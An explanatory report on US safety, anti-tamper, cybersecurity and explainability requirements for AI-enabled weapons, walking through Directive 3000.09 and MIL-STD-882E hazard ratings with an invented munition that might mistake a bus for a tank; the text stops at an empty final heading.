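# Safety, anti-tamper, cybersecurity and explainability requirements for AI-enabled weapons

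## What the rules say and which weapons they cover

Artificial intelligence helps some weapons find, identify and track targets, and in a few weapons software also chooses which target to attack. Defence ministries that buy such weapons set rules for their design, and the United States has published the most detailed ones. The core of the US rules is Directive 3000.09, which binds all of the Department of Defense. The latest public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. Paragraph 1.2.a requires weapons to be safe by design, hard to tamper with, secure against cyber attack, and built on technology that people can audit and explain.

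Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012. Neither that version nor its successor bans autonomous weapons or requires a "human in the loop". That phrase had never appeared in the department's policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which the think tank CSIS published before the 2023 revision.

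### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons

The department classifies weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The usual example is the Israeli Harpy. A crew launches it towards an area, where it circles until it detects an enemy radar signal, then dives on the source. A semi-autonomous weapon system is designed to engage only the targets, or specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. For example, a pilot who fires an AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile, has already selected the target aircraft. The missile switches on its own radar late in the flight and homes in on the aircraft.

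An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also selects and engages targets by itself, but an operator watches it and can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. In automatic mode, for example, the Phalanx gun on many warships detects, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles, and the crew can stop it.

Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on the meaning of "specific target group", which covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. A munition that crews send only against a column they have already found is therefore semi-autonomous, while one that they send into a valley to attack any tank of a given model is autonomous, even if the two have the same seeker and software. For homing missiles, the class also depends on tactics. For a missile to count as semi-autonomous, the crew must fire it so that, when the seeker switches on, the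 chosen target is probably the only one in its "acquisition basket", the region in which it can find something to home in on.

None of these definitions mentions AI. Phalanx entered service decades before neural networks could recognise objects reliably, and a semi-autonomous missile may use a neural network in its seeker. The design requirements in paragraph 1.2.a apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Only certain autonomous weapons also need the senior review, in which top defence officials approve a weapon before formal development and again before fielding.

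The directive covers the whole life of a weapon, from design to use in combat, and every kind of force, lethal or not. It excludes cyber weapons, unarmed platforms, unguided or manually guided munitions, mines and unexploded ordnance. In 2023 the department added an exclusion for autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems".

That last exclusion leaves the status of much military AI unclear, because much of it runs in software that combines sensor feeds and proposes targets to staff, not in the weapons themselves. A chatbot from the company Anthropic helped the US military identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, a September 2026 news agency report based on the *Washington Post*. By contrast, the department is not publicly known to use that company's model or any other frontier model (the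 most capable general-purpose kind) inside autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Whether paragraph 1.2.a covers targeting software therefore depends on whether the software counts as part of a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for a new definition that treats the software which selects targets and times strikes as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers updating the existing definitions to replacing them.

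### What a trained model is

In ordinary software, programmers write the rules. A rule in a ship's air-defence computer might label an aircraft hostile if it flies above a set speed, heads for the ship and does not answer a radio query about its identity. A reviewer can read that rule, look up the speed and work out how the program will label any aircraft.

A trained model gets its behaviour differently. Take a neural network that sorts camera pictures into tanks, lorries and buses. A colour picture of 640 by 640 points reaches the network as 1,228,800 numbers, three for each point. The network consists of many small units, and each unit computes

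f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are multipliers called weights, b is a constant, and f is a simple function, often one that replaces any negative sum with zero. Each layer's results become the next layer's inputs, and the last layer produces a score each for "tank", "lorry" and "bus".

Nobody picks the weights by hand. Engineers start from random values and run the network on pictures that people have already labelled. A formula called the loss, L, measures how far the scores are from the correct labels. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss, and the training program moves each weight a small step that way:

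w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. After many thousands of rounds the engineers have a file of weights, often millions of them, with which the network labels most of the training pictures correctly.

The code that runs the network is short and would be much the same if the network distinguished cats from dogs. The information that distinguishes a tank from a bus is in the weights, and in general no single weight represents "turret" or "tracks". A reviewer can read every weight and still be unable to predict the score for a new picture without running the network on it. If most of the training pictures of tanks showed them on mud, the network may respond partly to mud and give a bus on a muddy road a high score for "tank", even though the code contains no mistake. Engineers can catch this flaw by testing, but only if they include pictures of buses on mud.

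A learned component is a part of a weapon's software that gets its behaviour from training data in this way. Learned components pose a difficulty for the directive because the older methods of checking weapon software depend on a competent person being able to tell what the software will do by reading it.

### Paragraph 1.2.a, clause by clause

The paragraph begins with a general requirement that designers build each weapon so that the people who command and operate it can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. The department does not define "appropriate", and the rest of the paragraph is the closest it comes to explaining the term.

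Sub-paragraph (1) covers testing and training. Developers must verify that the hardware and software meet their specification, validate that they do the job, and then test the system under realistic conditions. The armed services must establish training, doctrine and tactics. Together these measures must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures, and that it is robust enough to minimize failures and their consequences. The weapon must also complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator.

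The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) stated that the measures would "ensure" these results. "Sufficient confidence" is a weaker standard but probably the more honest wording, since no programme of tests can guarantee how a complex weapon will behave against an opponent who is trying to confuse it. The 2012 version also limited engagements only in time, while the newer version adds a limit on area.

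Sub-paragraph (2) contains the requirements on safety, tampering, cyber security and explanation. It first requires protection in keeping with the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or of unauthorised parties interfering with the weapon. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. A missile battery that could bring down an airliner therefore needs far stronger safeguards than a jammer that can only cut a drone's radio link. The directive does not specify how much stronger, and leaves that to the standards it cites.

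The department also changed this wording in 2023. The old text referred to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", which suggests an enemy who takes over the weapon. The new wording, "interfering with the operation of the system", also covers an enemy who never gains control but feeds false signals to a seeker or paints a pattern on a roof to mislead a classifier.

Sub-paragraph (2) lists three items. Item (a) requires hardware and software to have appropriate system safety, anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity. System safety is the engineering discipline of finding hazards, ranking and reducing their risk, and having a named authority accept the remaining risk. If an adversary obtains a weapon, anti-tamper measures prevent or delay the extraction or alteration of its critical technology. Item (b) adds human-machine interfaces and controls.

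Item (c), the explainability clause, requires designers to use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Read literally, "explainable by" (rather than "explainable to") means that designers meet the explainability duty if relevant personnel can explain the technology, even if the weapon itself produces no explanation. Including data sources makes sense for learned components, because their behaviour comes from their training data.

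The directive does not define "relevant personnel". The phrase also appears in "Traceable", one of the department's five ethical principles for AI, which the directive reproduces. That principle requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers built it and how forces operate it, with the help of auditable methods, data sources and design documents. A development engineer, test official, safety reviewer or accident investigator would work with such materials over weeks. Operators might be among the relevant personnel for some purposes, but the clause does not identify them as its intended audience.

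Operators have their own provision, sub-paragraph (3), and it sets a lower bar. So that operators can make informed decisions about engaging targets, the interface must meet three conditions:

- Trained operators can readily understand it, for instance because it shows clearly which actions they must perform and which the system will perform.
- It gives them transparent feedback on the status of the system.
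- It gives them clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

A screen that shows a weapon as armed, in automatic mode and following three objects gives feedback on status. It could satisfy sub-paragraph (3) without indicating why the software has labelled one of the three a missile launcher. The department expects training to fill part of that gap. Elsewhere, the directive requires the services to make sure that operators and commanders understand how a system's autonomy functions and where its limits lie. This gives them general knowledge of the weapon beforehand, but doesn't explain why the software has identified a particular target on the screen.

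The 2012 directive had no counterpart to the explainability clause. Its sub-paragraph (2) had only two items, one on "safeties", anti-tamper mechanisms and information assurance (an older name for much of cybersecurity) and one on interfaces. Its policy paragraphs did not mention artificial intelligence. The interface had to give operators "traceable" feedback on system status, and in 2023 the department changed that word to "transparent" without saying what difference it intended. Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the new directive an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons and judged that it revised the old policy without radically changing it. That judgment seems fair for the directive as a whole, although item (c) was a real addition for weapons with learned components.

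The 2023 revision also removed a safeguard. In 2012 the department required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not select new targets by itself if it lost communications. A weapon designed to do this would presumably now count as autonomous and face the rules for that class.

### What counts as failure

Much of the directive aims to minimise failures, so how much it requires depends on what counts as a failure. The department defines failure broadly, as a real or perceived loss of intended function, or an inability to perform as designed or intended. The causes it lists include human error, malfunctions, coding errors, jamming, decoys, cyber attack, infiltration of the industrial supply chain and unforeseen situations on the battlefield.

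That list counts enemy action as a cause of failure, so a developer must still account for a spoofed sensor even if the weapon worked correctly on the data it received. The list is expressly incomplete, and it does not name bad or unrepresentative training data. The network that has learned to respond to mud contains no coding error and has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. It still fails under the general definition, because it does not perform as its designers intended, but an engineer who checked only the listed causes could miss the problem.

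The last part of the definition says that minimising failure means reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting ...", not seeking the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. A ship's gun that never fired would not hit a friendly aircraft, but it would not stop a missile either. Safety therefore requires weighing the harm from unintended engagements against the harm from failing to engage, and the directive gives no number for the acceptable level. The department's under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

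### The documents behind each duty

The directive contains almost no engineering detail. The department refers developers to other documents for that, and its references are much fuller for some duties than for others.

| Duty | Documents that the directive cites |
|---|---|
| System safety | Military Standard 882E |
| Anti-tamper | Instruction 5000.83, on protecting technology and programmes, in the lists of duties for the services and for senior reviewers |
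| Cybersecurity | Instruction 8500.01; Instruction 5000.89 for cyber testing |
| Human-machine interface | None |
| Transparency, audit and explanation | None in the clause itself; the AI ethical principles and the department's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway elsewhere |

For anti-tamper, item (a) of sub-paragraph (2) cites only Instruction 8500.01, a cybersecurity policy, and Military Standard 882E, a safety standard. Paragraph 1.2.a therefore points to no guidance on protecting a captured weapon. The detailed anti-tamper policy is in Instruction 5000.83 and other instructions on protecting technology.

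The safety citation was added in 2023; the 2012 text cited no safety standard. The cybersecurity citation has changed with the department's own rules. The original 2012 text cited a 2002 directive on information assurance. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), as amended on 8 May 2017, cited Instruction 8500.01, which the current directive still cites.

Developers have principles and a strategy for explainability but no technical standard. The directive assigns the under secretary for research and engineering and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to turn the principles into "concrete, testable requirements". Before fielding, senior reviewers must check a list of points that includes system safety, anti-tamper, cybersecurity and an understandable interface. Explainability is not on that list and is covered only by the general requirement of consistency with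 the ethical principles.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that projects follow guidance of this kind unevenly. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October audit by the Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal programmes for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials from 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects about six "responsible AI" tenets from a 2021 memo, which grew out of the earlier ethical principles. Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Still, the review's director pointed out that the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction. The explainability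 clause is in a similar position, because the directive imposes the duty but less binding documents describe what it involves.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update to Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year after that. (Department of War has been a secondary name for the Department of Defense since September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains.)

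The deadline passed without a public text. IANS reported that the department had not released the revised version by late September, and no new version was publicly known as of 6 December 2026. The January 2023 wording is therefore still the latest public version, and it is unknown whether or how the update will change the clauses on safety, tampering, cybersecurity and explainability.

The memorandum gives some hints about the update, which must be consistent with the memorandum's policy section. That section requires the AI that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and the White House defines each term. Robustness, for example, includes maintaining a level of performance outside the intended operating conditions, and controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. The section also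 calls for rigorous testing and security measures, and for protection against outsiders, including vendors, who could disable or alter a system. The directive's safety and cybersecurity clauses fit well with these requirements, and anti-tamper has at least some basis in them.

The four properties do not include explainability or auditability. An official can monitor a system's outcomes and switch it off without an explanation of why it produced them. The memorandum neither forbids nor requires the department to keep item (c), which makes that clause the easiest of the requirements to weaken or drop. According to IANS, the final document from United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in September 2026 lost its references to explainability and traceability after long revisions by US and Russian diplomats. That document is non-binding and has no direct effect on Pentagon policy, but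 it shows that such language can be removed.

The department is planning for weapons nearer the autonomous end of its scale. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, covers a revised targeting doctrine that officials approved in April. The doctrine describes a future shift from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If the doctrine becomes practice, more operators will be supervisors who watch a status display and can stop an engagement that software has begun.

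## System safety: finding and ranking hazards under MIL-STD-882E

Directive 3000.09 cites one engineering standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882E. The US military has used some edition of this standard since 1969. The Department of Defense published the current edition as *System Safety* (2012) and amended it on 27 September 2023. The entry in GlobalSpec's standards catalogue, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists the amended text as the active version.

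MIL-STD-882E sets out a procedure and leaves the design to the engineers, so it contains no rule on how accurate a target classifier must be. A programme must look for the ways its weapon could cause accidental harm, rank them, reduce the risks, and get an official with the right authority to accept whatever risk remains. The procedure binds a contractor only if the contract cites the standard. Even then, only the definitions and general requirements apply automatically, and the contract must name each of the more detailed analyses the programme office wants. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide to the software part of the standard, urges programme offices to name these analyses because developers otherwise have no contractual basis for the work.

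### Hazards, mishaps and an example

MIL-STD-882E defines a mishap as an event that results in unintentional death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, and a causal factor is whatever triggers the hazard. Risk combines the severity of the mishap with its probability.

An invented example shows how these terms fit together. A crew launches a small winged munition, which circles over a valley and films the vehicles below. A neural network labels each vehicle, and when a vehicle's score for "tank" passes a set threshold, the munition dives on that vehicle. Suppose this network, too, learned from pictures in which most tanks stood on mud. The hazard is that the network labels a civilian bus as a tank while the munition is armed. The biased training pictures are a causal factor, and the mishap is the strike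 that kills the passengers.

### From the hazard log to the risk rating

The process has eight steps. In the first, the programme manager and the contractor write down how they will manage hazards and set up a hazard tracking system, a log that both the government and the contractor can consult. For each hazard, the log records the possible mishap, the risk before and after countermeasures, the evidence that the countermeasures work, and every decision to accept risk.

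Engineers then search for hazards in the hardware, the software, the points where people and machine interact, and the environment where forces will use the weapon, from its first design to its disposal. They also draw on accident records and experience with similar weapons. For weapons without a crew on board, they can start from the lists in the Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021). The guide includes firing upon unintended targets among its five example mishaps, and its lists of concerns include "erroneous target discrimination" and differences between training data and real mission data. The bus therefore belongs in the log, beside more traditional entries such as a munition that arms itself in its launch tube.

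In the third step, engineers assess the risk, beginning with severity. They assign each mishap to the highest severity category for which it meets at least one criterion.

| Severity category | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible and significant | $10 million or more |
| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible and significant | $1 million to under $10 million |
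| 3 Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Reversible and moderate | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4 Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

A strike on the bus is Catastrophic, and so is a strike on a van with only a driver inside, because one death is enough for the highest severity category. The crash of a $10 million unmanned aircraft in an empty desert is also Catastrophic.

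The standard then describes six levels of probability in words, from "likely to occur often in the life of an item" to a hazard that designers have removed altogether. A non-binding appendix gives example numerical bands. Severity and probability together give a code such as 1C, and a matrix converts the code into one of four risk levels.

| Probability level | Example band | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Marginal (3) | Negligible (4) |
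|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B Probable | 1 in 100 to under 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to under 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D Remote | 1 in 1,000,000 to under 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E Improbable | Under 1 in 1,000,000 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
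| F Eliminated | Cannot occur | – | – | – | – |

The bands are based on the number of mishaps divided by a measure of exposure. The appendix suggests several measures, such as missile firings, flight hours and years of service, and the choice can change the result. Suppose trials indicate that the munition hits a civilian vehicle once in 500 launches. That rate, 0.002 per launch, is Occasional, so the code is 1C and the risk is High. If the munition examines 20 vehicles on an average flight, an engineer could also report one error in 10,000 vehicles examined. That rate is Remote, so the code becomes 1D and the risk drops to Serious, although the weapon is the same. The standard requires the programme to document its numerical definitions but doesn't prescribe any, so readers need to check which denominator a rating uses.

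The Remote band is also very wide. Over 10,000 launches, a weapon at the bottom of the band would be expected to hit 0.01 civilian vehicles and one at the top nearly ten, yet both would be rated Serious. A hazard that can kill is never rated below Medium unless designers eliminate it, and training, doctrine and warnings, however good, do not qualify a hazard as "Eliminated".

### Choosing countermeasures and accepting what remains

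In the fourth and fifth steps, engineers identify possible countermeasures and implement the ones they choose. The Department of Defense ranks five kinds of countermeasure from most to least effective, and designers should move down the list only when the better options are not feasible or do not reduce the risk enough. For the bus, the list might look like this.

1. **Eliminate the hazard by choosing another design.** The department could buy a munition that flies only to a spot an operator has marked with a laser. No classifier would then choose the target. The operator could still mark the wrong vehicle, but that is a separate hazard with its own entry in the log.
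2. **Alter the design to reduce the risk.** Engineers could raise the score at which the munition attacks. They could also fit a smaller warhead, which might kill fewer people but would leave the severity at Catastrophic as long as one person could die.
3. **Add engineered features or devices that interrupt the sequence.** A second sensor with its own processor could keep the warhead unarmed unless it, too, detects a tracked armoured vehicle.
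4. **Provide warning devices.** The control station could sound an alert when a vehicle's score is only just above the threshold.
5. **Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.** Commanders could forbid launches until scouts have checked the valley for civilian traffic.

For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, programmes should avoid relying on the fifth kind alone. The order is only a preference. The goal is the lowest acceptable risk "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance", and the performance constraint matters a great deal for weapons. A service that wants a munition to find its own targets will reject the laser, because the laser removes that capability. A higher threshold spares more buses but also reduces performance, because more tanks escape.

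An operator who approves each shot does not fit clearly into one category on the standard's list of protections. A switch that physically prevents the firing circuit from closing without the operator's command is an engineered feature. But the operator's judgment about when to give that command comes from training and procedure, the weakest kind of protection under the standard.

The sixth step is to verify that each measure is present and validate that it works, through analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection. An inspector can confirm that the factory fitted the second sensor, but only trials with buses, lorries and tanks can show whether it can distinguish between them.

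The person authorized by the department's acquisition rules must then accept the remaining risk before people, equipment or the environment are exposed to it. For High and Serious risks, a "user representative" of equal rank must also formally agree. When the weapon enters service, this is a command or agency that represents its users. For tests, it is the command responsible for the people and equipment at risk. This process includes representation for the soldiers who handle the munition, but not for the passengers on the bus.

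Local rules can change what a rating means. The Air Force's Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test centre, uses its own matrix, which records the standard's Serious risks as Medium. The centre's commander can accept High risks without consulting anyone outside the centre, and higher safety offices learn of the decision within five working days after it is made.

The eighth step lasts until the weapon leaves service. The programme office updates the log as the software, users, missions and accident data change. If a hazard proves worse than engineers thought, an official must accept the risk again at its revised level. Engineers should therefore recheck the entry for the bus when the classifier is updated, or when the weapon moves from a desert to a country with muddy roads.

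### How much control the software has

Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from records of similar valves. The Department of Defense considers such estimates "difficult at best" for software, since most programs are specific to one application and have no comparable history. It therefore has engineers assess how much control the software has over dangerous hardware, and whether anything else could step in if the software went wrong. They use the answers to assign the software to one of five control categories. The category and the severity of the mishap together determine a software criticality index from 1, the most critical, to 5.

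| Software control category | Meaning | Index if Catastrophic | If Critical | If Marginal | If Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | Controls safety-significant hardware, and no control entity can detect a fault and intervene to prevent the mishap | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
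| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a control entity must complete, or supplies safety-critical information for decisions, with redundant, independent mechanisms covering each hazardous condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | Supplies safety-related information for decisions, but avoiding a mishap requires no operator action | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | Neither controls such hardware nor supplies safety-significant information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

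The names of the first two categories are confusing because Directive 3000.09 uses the same words for classes of weapon. The standard's categories apply to individual software functions and depend on whether anything can intervene, not on who selects the target. A missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft is semi-autonomous under the directive, but if nobody can call it back, the software that steers it could well be in category 1.

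The index determines the level of rigor, meaning the amount of analysis and testing that the software must receive.

| Index | Level of rigor | Risk to record if the work is missing or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing | High |
| 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing | Serious |
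| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | Safety testing | Low |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers have found that the software does not affect safety | None |

An index of 1 does not mean that the design is bad. It means that the software needs the most work before anyone can judge its contribution to risk. The last column gives programmes a way around that work. A manager who lacks the money or time for it can record the contribution at the level shown and ask the proper authority to accept it. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities concede that budgets and schedules may influence which tasks a programme keeps, and warn that the system will probably carry more risk as a result. They expect a developer to be able to answer two questions at the end: "How did you meet LOR requirements?" and "Where is the evidence?" (LOR is the level of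 rigor.)

Their guide also explains how to find the functions that need an index. Analysts list everything the system does, including functions that bought-in components can perform but no specification mentions. For each function, they consider what would follow if it did not happen, went wrong, or happened out of sequence or at the wrong time. If the munition's labelling function produced no label, the munition would fly past a tank, and if it produced the wrong label, the munition might hit the bus. If the arming command came out of sequence, the warhead could be live before the network had finished. A correct label that arrived two seconds late might be applied to a bus that had driven into the tank's place. Analysts assign each function the severity of its worst outcome and trace it to the software modules that carry it out.

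They use the severity before any countermeasures, so a programme cannot lower the index by arguing that a safeguard would limit the damage. Safeguards affect the index only through the control category. For the munition that fires alone, nobody can intervene between the label and the dive, so the labelling software is in category 1. The mishap is Catastrophic, so the index is 1 and the programme must do the full set of analyses, including analysis of the code.

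That last analysis is less useful for a learned component than for a conventional fuze, because the labels depend more on the weights than on the code. This is one difficulty in applying the standard to AI. More generally, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a department working group had listed 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024. A revised edition may follow.

### When an operator's approval counts as a safeguard

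Now suppose the munition sends its proposed target to an operator and attacks only if the operator presses "confirm". A programme office might put the software in category 3 because a control entity must complete the command. The index would then be 2, and reviewers could skip code analysis.

The full definition of category 3 requires redundant, independent mechanisms for each hazardous condition, in addition to the person who completes the command. It also assumes redundant sources of safety-significant information and a response within the time available. An operator who sees only a map symbol marked "tank" has no second source. If the network has mistaken a bus for a tank, the operator will make the same mistake, and requiring a button press does not make the bus safer. That arrangement belongs in category 2 at best. For a Catastrophic mishap, categories 1 and 2 both give an index of 1,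 so adding the operator does not change the index.

The standard's definitions count against using category 4 for the bus. A programme might argue for it because the software merely informs a human decision, and the index would then be only 3. But category 4 covers "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for Marginal and Negligible harm, while information that could lead to a death is "safety-critical". The standard isn't entirely consistent here, because its table includes a cell for category 4 and Catastrophic severity.

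Category 2 covers displays that require an operator to act immediately, but only if the operator has enough time to respond. (The printed condition, that the time available "does not exceed" the time required, is backwards, presumably by mistake.) If the operator has two seconds before the munition acts and a proper check takes ten, the operator cannot prevent the mishap and the software is effectively in category 1. The standard gives no figure for how long people need to check such a recommendation, so this has to be found by experiment.

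Another appendix offers example criteria for rating a defect that testers have found in the software. The rating depends on how many independent interlocks or human actions remain to prevent the defect from causing a Catastrophic or Critical outcome. The risk is High with none, Serious with one, Medium with two and Low with three. A plain reading of these criteria and the category definitions gives the following results for the munition.

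| Arrangement | Control category | Index | Risk if a defect makes the network label the bus a tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software fires alone | 1 | 1 | High |
| Operator must confirm but sees only the network's label | 1 or 2 | 1 | High |
| Operator must confirm, with a separate live picture and enough time | 2 | 1 | Serious |
| The same, and a second sensor can also block arming | 3 | 2 | Medium |

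The third row could be stricter. The High risk criterion mentions only interlocks, while the Serious risk criterion mentions an interlock "or human action". When a person is the only remaining protection, both criteria fit, and a cautious assessor could choose High.

Independence also depends on the fault. Unprocessed video from the munition's own camera would let the operator catch a bad label, but it wouldn't help if dust on the lens had made the bus unrecognisable to the operator too. A geographical limit that keeps the warhead unarmed outside the valley is an interlock, but it doesn't protect a bus inside the valley, so it shouldn't count towards the total for this hazard.

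The Department of Defense's 2021 guide for unmanned systems recommends that firing require at least two separate messages in the right order, each from a distinct action by whoever controls the weapon. This protects well against a knocked switch or an electrical fault, but not against mistaken identity, because an operator who sincerely believes that a bus is a tank will send both messages. One of the guide's examples shows a better safeguard against mistaken identity, in which a controller asks permission to fire on friendly troops and a commander who has identified them correctly refuses. The refusal counts as another human action because the commander had different information.

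The "control entity" does not have to be a person either. The 2012 standard lists no definition of the term, and the guide defines it as a human or software with authority to command the system. If engineers apply that definition to category 3, a second program could complete the firing command. The guide similarly encourages "deterministic checkpoints", where an operator or a simple, fully testable program reviews what the AI plans to do and approves or stops it. For engagement itself, however, the guide states a preference for human control over weapon release. Where software gives the consent, an operator must have set or verified the criteria beforehand. A programme may depart from these recommendations if it documents its reasons and the authority that accepts risk agrees.

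### What Change 1 added on civilian harm

The 2012 foreword committed the department to protecting personnel from accidental death and injury, and did not mention civilians. In August 2022 Lloyd Austin, then secretary of defense, approved an action plan to reduce civilian harm. The plan required an update of MIL-STD-882E by the end of September 2023, so that safety reviews of future weapons would cover features that protect civilians. It named three: a way to render a weapon safe, a pre-planned way to abort after launch, and adjustable explosive yield. The department issued the update, Change 1, three days before the deadline.

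The amendment is modest. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, lists three additions of substance:

- The foreword now includes "mitigating risk of civilian harm" among the department's commitments, and names planners who work on civilian harm among the people who should use the standard.
- A new definition of civilian harm covers deaths and injuries among civilians and damage to civilian objects as a result of military operations. It also takes in, as far as practicable, wider effects such as the loss of essential services.
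- Civilian-harm requirements join a list of examples of requirements that a programme must identify, put into its specifications and pass on to subcontractors. Noise standards and pollution rules are on the same list.

The other changes that Hales describes are minor, such as updated references and clearer contract language. The additions include none of the three features in Austin's plan and do not change the severity categories, the risk matrix or the software tables. A death was already Catastrophic, so the rating for the bus stays the same. The practical difference comes earlier in the process. If another policy requires the munition to have an abort command, for example, the programme has to treat that as a safety requirement and make its suppliers meet it.

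Pentagon officials connect the amendment with autonomous weapons. In *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, a presentation on protecting civilians, DeLuca and Vega (2024) place the amended standard alongside the system safety, anti-tamper and cybersecurity clauses of Directive 3000.09.

### An accident standard for a weapon

MIL-STD-882E is meant to prevent death and damage, but it can be applied to a munition designed to cause both, largely because it defines a mishap as an event that causes unintentional harm. Destroying an enemy tank is therefore not a mishap if the users intended it. When the munition destroys the bus, the deaths are unintentional and the event is a mishap, even though every part worked and the software fired at the object it had selected.

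Whether a state is safe therefore depends on what the weapon is doing. The Department of Defense explains in its guide for unmanned systems that "weapons armed" is an unsafe state during transport but a safe one when engaging a target. Like the directive, the standard balances safety against the weapon's effectiveness.

The definition of a mishap fits less well when commanders foresee harm to civilians and accept it. Suppose an officer attacks a real tank knowing that the blast will probably kill two people in a nearby house. Their deaths are not the aim, but the officer expects them, so it is doubtful that they count as a mishap. The standard treats environmental damage from planned events as a mishap but makes no similar provision for people. Change 1's definition of civilian harm is broader and covers casualties from military operations whether or not anyone foresaw them. A programme that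 logs only mishaps in the narrow sense could therefore miss unacceptable collateral damage, which Directive 3000.09 requires it to minimise.

### Whether enemy action counts

The enemy may also cause the mistake, for instance by painting a pattern on a bus roof that makes the network classify the bus as a tank. The standard defines a hazard as a "real or potential condition" that could lead to a mishap, whether or not the cause is a malfunction. The department's rules on reporting accidents, which the Air Force quotes in a list of safety terms, define a mishap as an unplanned event and include injury to outsiders "caused by DoD activities". The painted bus seems to meet both definitions, because an American weapon would kill the passengers and nobody on the American side would have planned their deaths. A munition that enemy gunners shoot down onto a house is a harder case, because whose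 activity caused the damage is debatable.

The guide for unmanned systems is more explicit, listing jamming and hostile takeover of the controls among its hazardous scenarios and a system that obeys enemy operators among its concerns. The directive also includes enemy countermeasures among the causes of failure, so engineers have good grounds for putting deception in the hazard log.

Rating it is more difficult. The probability bands suit causes that do not adapt, such as worn parts or bad weather, because their past rates are some guide to future ones. The figure of one civilian vehicle in 500 launches came from trials in which nobody was trying to fool the camera. An enemy who wants the Americans to hit a bus can use a pattern that works every day once he discovers it. Engineers could enter the disguised bus as a separate hazard and rate it Frequent, which makes the risk High, until they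 add a safeguard that the paint does not affect.

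## Showing that components trained on data are safe

The level-of-rigor method in MIL-STD-882E assumes that the more closely engineers analyse a program's requirements, design and code, the better they know what it will do. This assumption holds reasonably well for written rules but poorly for components trained on data, such as the labelling software of the munition in the valley, which has a criticality index of 1.

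### What analysis reveals about a network

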